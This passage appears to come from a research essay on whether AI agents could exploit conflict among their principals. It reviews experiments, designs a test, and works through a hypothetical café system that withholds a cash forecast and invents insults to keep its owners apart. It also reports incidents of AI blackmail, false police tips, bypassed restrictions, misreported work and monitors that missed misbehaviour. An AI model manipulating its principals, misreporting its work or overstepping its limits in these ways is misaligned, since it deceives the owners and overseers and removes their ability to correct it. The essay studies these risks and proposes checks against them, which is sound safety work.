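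Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch from the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. The relative figures make the increases sound larger than they were. Disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts rose by 189 per cent, but only from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The exception was Llama's social-media disinformation, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent.

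These audiences were not principals, and everyone in an audience read the same messages, so the experiment could not show whether a model would learn to tell each listener something different. It still suggests a risk in training an agent on its principals' approval, since a minister and a legislature might each reward the report they liked best.

### Which findings the experiments support

| Experiment | Does the model serve several principals? | What a bad result shows |
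|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, instructions and scheduling | Yes | The model fails to settle a conflict |
| Yang and colleagues, private information | Yes | A user exploits the model, or the model refuses someone entitled to an answer |
| Fan and colleagues | Yes | The same failures, despite checks outside the model |
| Li and Shi | No | An outsider exploits the model, or the model refuses its own principal |
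| Huang and colleagues | No | An outsider exploits the model |
| Chupilkin | No | Answers differ between audiences, for unknown reasons |
| El and Zou | No | Training on approval makes the model less truthful |

None of these experiments tests whether a model exploits a conflict among its principals. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found none that does, although a single search could easily have missed one. The results so far are poor evidence that models would not exploit such a conflict, because none of the models serving several principals had anything to gain from more discretion.

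*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an agent has reason to hide or distort information under three conditions: its goal may conflict with its principal's, it knows things the principal does not, and it is aware of oversight. These conditions help identify what such a test would need. Muses-Bench gives models private information but no conflicting goal.

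### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment could put a model in charge of the inspectorate. The minister and the legislature would each have a private channel to the model, and could overturn its decision only by agreeing on another number. The model would have the accident and cost figures and could decide what to tell each principal.

The model would also need a reward for discretion. In each run, the experimenters could give it a target between 200 and 600 inspections and reward it for ending close to that target. If the target changed from run to run, the model would benefit from being free to choose rather than from arguing for one particular policy. The instructions should not tell it to mislead anyone, because if it obeyed, the experiment would show only that it can mislead people when told to.

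In half of the runs, the principals would start out agreeing on 400 inspections. In the other half, they would start out wanting 350 and 450. Starting them at 200 and 600 would be a mistake, because the model could then choose any target without being overruled and would have no reason to interfere. A comparison model would do the same job without the reward.

| | Principals united at 400 | Principals at 350 and 450 |
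|---|---|---|
| Model without the reward | Shows how often errors or honest reports divide the principals | Shows how much discretion the existing division leaves to an agent |
| Model with the reward | Extra disagreement suggests that the model fosters conflict | Extra misleading messages suggest that the model exploits the existing division |

Suppose each combination has 200 runs, and principals who start out united end up divided in 6 runs without the reward and 30 with it. The reward then probably accounts for about 24 of the 30. The experimenters could conclude this without knowing what the model intended, but they would still have to read its messages, because the principals might have divided over something true that both were entitled to know.

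The experimenters should also compare how far the rewarded model finishes from its target when the principals are united and when they are divided. A model could send many misleading messages without getting any closer to its target, which would mean it tried to gain discretion and failed.

Further runs could test whether a model is acting strategically or out of habit. The minister and the legislature could swap languages and job titles, so that a model's bias towards one language or title would not be mistaken for strategy. In some runs, both principals could read every message. If the rewarded model misled them in private but told the truth when both could read its messages, it would be responding to the risk of exposure, as a strategic agent would. Other runs could let the principals talk to each other directly and tell the model that they were doing so.

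People should play the principals in at least some runs. When Yang and colleagues changed the model that played the users in their scheduling task, success rates fell by 3 to 28 points. Simulated principals might likewise be much easier or harder to divide than human ones.

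## Whether an AI-run organization could gain discretion by fostering conflict

AI-run organizations already exist on a small scale. Fortune (2026) described a café and a shop that Andon Labs, a startup, operates through groups of AI agents, with a lead agent acting as chief executive. The café's lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers. At the shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

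An organization like this could gain discretion by setting its principals against each other if five things were true:

1. It has several principals who could disagree.
2. It controls much of what they learn.
3. Something in its training or goals favours more discretion.
4. Conflict would stop the principals from restraining it, and would not provoke them to do so.
5. Nobody would notice until it had gained something worth having.

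The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. But the premises are not independent, because a firm that lets its AI system handle all communication with the owners makes the second, fourth and fifth all more likely.

### An investor and a founder

Suppose an AI system runs a chain of cafés and decides how many to open next year. It answers to a founder and an investor, who can overrule its decision only by signing a joint order. Both want to open 6 cafés, which would leave the firm with nine months of cash, while opening 12 would leave it with three months. The system's developers trained it to increase sales, so it leans towards 12, but if it chose 12 now, the founder and investor would order it to open 6.

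The system begins by sending the investor and the founder the same figures in a different order. The investor's briefing opens with expected sales and the founder's with staffing, and both include the cash forecast. This is an honest difference in emphasis. Both people still want 6, so the system has no discretion.

Next, the system leaves the cash forecast out of the investor's briefing, and he decides that he wants 10 cafés. The founder has seen the forecast and still wants 6. The two would not jointly overrule any number from 6 to 10, so the system picks 10, gaining four cafés by informing them selectively. As the blocking model predicts, the system would have gained nothing by frightening the founder into wanting 2 while the investor still wanted 6.

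When the founder complains, the system shows her the investor's message supporting 10. The message is genuine, so the system is playing its principals off against each other. This helps it defend the 10 but not increase it.

The founder then suggests a call with the investor to go through the figures. On the call, the investor would see the cash forecast and go back to 6, which would end the system's gain. The system tells the investor that the founder thinks he only wants a quick sale, and tells the founder that the investor has been asking who could replace her. Both claims are false, but they lead the two to cancel the call. The system has fostered conflict mainly to protect the discretion it had already gained by omission. It may also gain a little more. If the investor would now rather accept two cafés too many than negotiate with the founder, the system can open 12.

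| What the system does | Investor wants | Founder wants | Openings if only a joint order can change the plan | Openings if either can restore the old plan of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends both the same figures in a different order | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Withholds the cash forecast from the investor | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Shows the founder the investor's support | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Invents insults so that they stop talking | 10 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

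In the last column, the founder ends the system's gain by herself. This works only because stopping the system restores a plan she likes. If she could only freeze the expansion completely, she would let the 10 openings go ahead, because 10 is 4 more than she wants and none is 6 fewer. The investor might be able to withhold his next payment, but he has no reason to do so until he learns about the cash.

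The system would have done even better by persuading both principals to want 12, because then nobody would have objected. Fostering conflict is most useful to an agent that can persuade one principal but not the other.

### Who directs the system and what they can find out

A small AI-run business may have only one principal. Andon Labs built the café and shop operations and employs the shop's staff, so Luna may have no division among owners to exploit. Larger firms usually take on investors, and some safety proposals would add overseers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recommend that AI companies set up an overseeing board and a deployment team to supervise the advanced systems they use internally. If each body could direct the system separately, this safety measure would give the system multiple principals.

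An agent also has to know who its principals are, and AI shopkeepers have been bad at this. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's offices run by Claudius, an agent based on Claude. During a vote on a name for the shop's new AI chief executive, a staff member claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius believed it, and after further confusion announced that an employee, Mihir, had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take control back from him.

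Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their newsroom, according to an article by Joanna Stern that To Vima republished. One reporter forged board minutes suspending the AI chief executive's powers and all profit-making. Claudius passed the minutes to the chief executive, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything in the shop became free.

In both cases people exploited the agent by claiming authority they didn't have, and the agent gained nothing. An agent this easy to fool would be poor at manipulating its principals. But these were 2025 models, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones. The cases also suggest that a quarrel could start in the café chain if the founder forged the investor's consent and the system passed it on without detecting the forgery.

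How much the system controls what the owners learn depends mostly on how they set up the firm. A system that keeps the accounts and writes every report can hide the cash position for a long time, unless the bank sends statements directly to both owners. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* quotes Paul Cragg, a security executive, as saying that agents sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report that the task went fine.

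### Changing a principal's mind

Leaving out the cash forecast works only if the investor doesn't ask for it. If he does, the system has to persuade him. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive AI systems are in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The team included researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

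In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI systems shifted these ratings about 13 points more than a neutral chat did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them about 8 points more, even though they had chosen the topics and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

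The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. An investor who accepts only a one-page briefing might therefore be harder to sway than one who discusses the expansion with the system for an hour.

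AI persuasion also affected how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking with professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This decline might not protect the investor, because the system needs him to favour 10 only until it signs the leases, and it can brief him every week until then.

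However, these participants did not know the persuader, and few had much at stake, whereas the investor has his own money in the firm and probably an accountant. The experiments also did not test whether an AI system can push two people who know each other in opposite directions. They make it more plausible that the system could win over one principal, but the same skill would help it bring the two principals to agreement.

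### Why a system might want more discretion

Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that a system whose goal conflicts with what its developers or users want will usually benefit from escaping their restrictions, whatever the goal is. They note that Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement.

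They also cite an experiment by Williams and colleagues that is closer to the café example. Language models trained to win good ratings from users learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. This suggests that a system trained on its principals' approval could learn to treat some of them differently from others without anyone intending it. But Dassanayake and colleagues thought in July 2025 that existing models probably could not sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world.

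Agents repeatedly went beyond their instructions in 2026. In a cybersecurity test that AISI ran in July, they took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as KRDO reported, and had switched off some safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary products would fail.

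The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes more cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October, in which Claude models submitted forms they should not have and bypassed restrictions on public data. One sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Later that month, Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reported that a Claude agent had got past a paywall to obtain vote counts in Georgia, although nobody had asked it to.

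Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed on 9 October to "persistence" (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Persistence could produce conflict among principals even if the system does not want discretion. For example, if the café system's task is to open 12 cafés and the founder objects, the system could treat the objection as a restriction and use the investor's support to get around it.

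None of these accounts describes an agent exploiting a disagreement among its principals. The closest case is AISI's test, in which the agent invented people to win a maintainer's approval, but the maintainer had no right to direct the agent.

In a detailed assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task or of attempts to evade oversight. However, one model, Claude Mythos 5, was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This shows a model adjusting its account to its audience, which is very different from creating conflict between two principals.

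The absence of such a case is weak evidence that agents would not do this. Most of these agents worked for a single organization, so they had no divided principals to exploit. Investigators were also looking for a different kind of misconduct. US agencies published guidance on 16 October that defines a "control incident" as a significant action that breaches the limits on an agent's task or on human oversight, and that no operator or attacker directed. Leaving a cash forecast out of the investor's briefing might qualify, but someone would first have to recognize that the omission was not just careless editing.

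### When conflict would stop the principals from acting

In the café example, conflict protects the system because the founder and investor can act only together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, a group can lose control when its members cannot come together to choose a goal, as would happen if the founder and investor stopped speaking to each other.

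Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without an AI system gaining any. An agent gains from deadlock only if its own choice takes effect while the principals argue. Suppose landlords want both owners' signatures on every lease. If the owners are too angry to sign, the firm opens no cafés. The owners have lost control of the expansion, but the system gets none of the 12 openings it wanted.

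Conflict can also draw attention to the agent. An investor who thinks the founder is plotting against him may hire an auditor, and a founder who fears dismissal may start keeping copies of everything. If they go to court, each side's lawyers will demand the system's records. Or one might buy the other out, and the system would then have a single principal with reason to examine how the quarrel began.

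The 2026 incidents show that a principal that needs nobody's consent can respond quickly once it knows of a problem. The Business Times reported that Anthropic restricted some of its agents' internet access after the cases it disclosed in October. On the day of the disclosure, Trump administration officials announced that AI companies must notify parties affected by such incidents.

The fourth premise is therefore likely to hold only in firms where the owners need each other's consent, the system's plan goes ahead by default, and the quarrel is bad enough to stop the owners talking but not so bad that they call in outsiders. An agent trying to arrange this would have to judge two people's tempers accurately, and it could lose all its discretion if it misjudged them.

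### How long the conduct could go unnoticed

The system needs only enough time to make its decision hard to reverse. If it can sign all the café leases within six weeks, it only has to keep the founder and the investor from comparing figures until then.

Some incidents have taken much longer than that to become public. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on the security company Manifold Security's list of 59 incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures gave the root cause in full.

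Companies often discover a problem well before they announce it, so 70 days overstates how long these incidents went unnoticed. But the list leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* describes two cases with very different delays. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its test system and contained the incident within an hour. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services Australia, the agency responsible, did not hear about it until 10 September.

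Keeping records does not guarantee that incidents are found quickly either. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three of the four incidents. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that this search missed, and Anthropic did not discover it until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

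A program can search for an internet address much more easily than for a misleading briefing. The investor's briefing looks complete by itself, and only a comparison with the founder's briefing reveals the omission. But the founder and investor each have one of the briefings, so if either forwarded theirs to the other, they could quickly find an omission that a search of the logs might miss. The fifth premise therefore depends heavily on whether the quarrel has stopped them from writing to each other.

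### Compared with a human manager

A human chief executive who tells the founder and the investor different stories has to find time for both conversations and remember what he said. An AI system can hold both conversations at once, along with hundreds of others, and adapt each one to the listener. It can also use several copies of itself. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated the July attack in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to Infosecurity Magazine. If agents can share information on that scale, the copies briefing two principals could keep their stories consistent.

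AI agents' memory is less reliable than this suggests, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not fit in that window. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought a full context window might also be part of why the newsroom shop failed. If a system relies on notes to remember which story it told the investor, an investigator could find those notes.

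Investigators can also rerun an AI system from any point in the record, which nobody can do with a human manager. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, a model stopped its attack once it realized the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so its original decision may have been luck. The founder and investor could have someone restart the café system from the morning it dropped the cash forecast and change one detail. If the system includes the forecast whenever the investor already wants 12 but leaves it out when he wants 6, bad editing is an unlikely explanation.

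Such tests are becoming less reliable because models now more often distinguish them from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report*. Logs can also be misleading. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

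Replacing the system is easier than replacing a chief executive who has friends on the staff, but the replacement may have the same fault. In a simulated exercise based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30 per cent of the time. If the founder and investor have to agree on a replacement, their quarrel also makes the system harder to replace, just as it makes the system's plan harder to overturn.

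An AI system probably has an advantage over a human manager while the conversations are going on, but is worse off once somebody investigates. A firm that keeps no logs, or never reads them, loses most of the benefit of being able to investigate an AI manager.

### Checks and what they cost

The easiest precaution is for the founder and the investor to compare the briefings they receive. Suppose the system sends them 500 pairs of briefings a year, of which 5 are seriously misleading. A program that catches 4 of the 5 but also flags a tenth of the harmless pairs will produce about 50 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, reading all the flagged pairs would take a person nearly 14 hours a year.

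Most false alarms will come from legitimate tailoring, such as leaving out a staffing section that the investor never wanted. Reviewers should therefore look for omissions that repeatedly favour the same outcome. One missing cash forecast could be an accident, but if every omission makes 12 openings look better, the system is probably biased, though it may not have planned the omissions.

The owners can also check by each asking the system the same question from their own account, such as how much cash the firm would have after opening 12 cafés. Language models' answers vary by chance, so each owner should ask several times in separate conversations. If the system mentions the three-month risk in 18 of 20 answers to the founder and 5 of 20 to the investor, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

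This exercise takes an hour or two and costs very little, but innocent differences can cause a false alarm. The system may be allowed to show payroll records to the founder but not to the investor, or it may be continuing an earlier conversation with one of them. A system that recognizes the exercise as a test might also behave unusually well, so the owners should ask about real decisions, when they would normally ask.

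Sharing records goes further, because it gives both owners everything the system has told either of them. Stix and colleagues recommend a version of this for AI companies, which would share critical information about their internal systems with selected staff and government agencies. But sharing records can greatly reduce confidentiality. The investor may also own part of a competing chain, and the founder may want to discuss her health or a possible sale in private.

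Long records also need a reviewer, and a second copy of the same model is a poor choice. In Project Vend, Claudius had an AI manager based on the same model, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought the two shared many of the same blind spots. Shared records can also cause the quarrels they are meant to prevent. For example, the founder might read an honest but blunt remark that the investor made about her, and the resulting quarrel would look like evidence against the system even if it had behaved perfectly.

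The owners should also track which of them the system asks for approval, in what order, and how each responds. A system that asks the founder for money, is refused, and then asks the investor without mentioning the refusal is looking for whichever owner will say yes. Infosecurity Magazine recommends that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, make and record each authorization decision. The record should include any human approval the action required.

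A log of requests is not enough if the system can get the same result without asking. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured which actions AI coding agents can carry out alone and which need someone else to take part. When OpenAI's Codex was set to ask the user for approval, 279 of the 597 possible actions needed a second participant. In the "full access" setting, none did. Another agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing, but the agent could still change the same files by running commands.

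The café owners should therefore test whether the system can get around a rule that both must approve large leases, for instance by splitting a lease into smaller contracts. Requiring two approvals slows every large decision, and the firm may lose a good site while one owner is on holiday. The approval log will also produce false alarms if the investor handles most of the finance, because the system will have a good reason to ask him more often. Requests that go to him straight after the founder has refused are more suspicious than a high total number of requests.

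Finally, either owner could have the power to halt an action alone. As the blocking model showed, unilateral powers can remove the agent's gain from disagreement if a halt restores something the person using it can accept. At the café firm, a halt could restore the last plan both owners approved and expire after ten days unless both renew it. The owners would have to speak to each other directly during those ten days, which Cason and Mui's experiments suggest is valuable in itself.

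A halt can be expensive, because the firm may lose a deposit or a site during the delay. Either owner can also use a halt to bargain, by blocking a lease the other badly wants until the other concedes something else. Most halts in an honestly run firm will come from ordinary disagreements about the business, so a rise in their number is weak evidence that the system is fostering conflict, unless the owners discover that they halted the plan over something only the system had told them.
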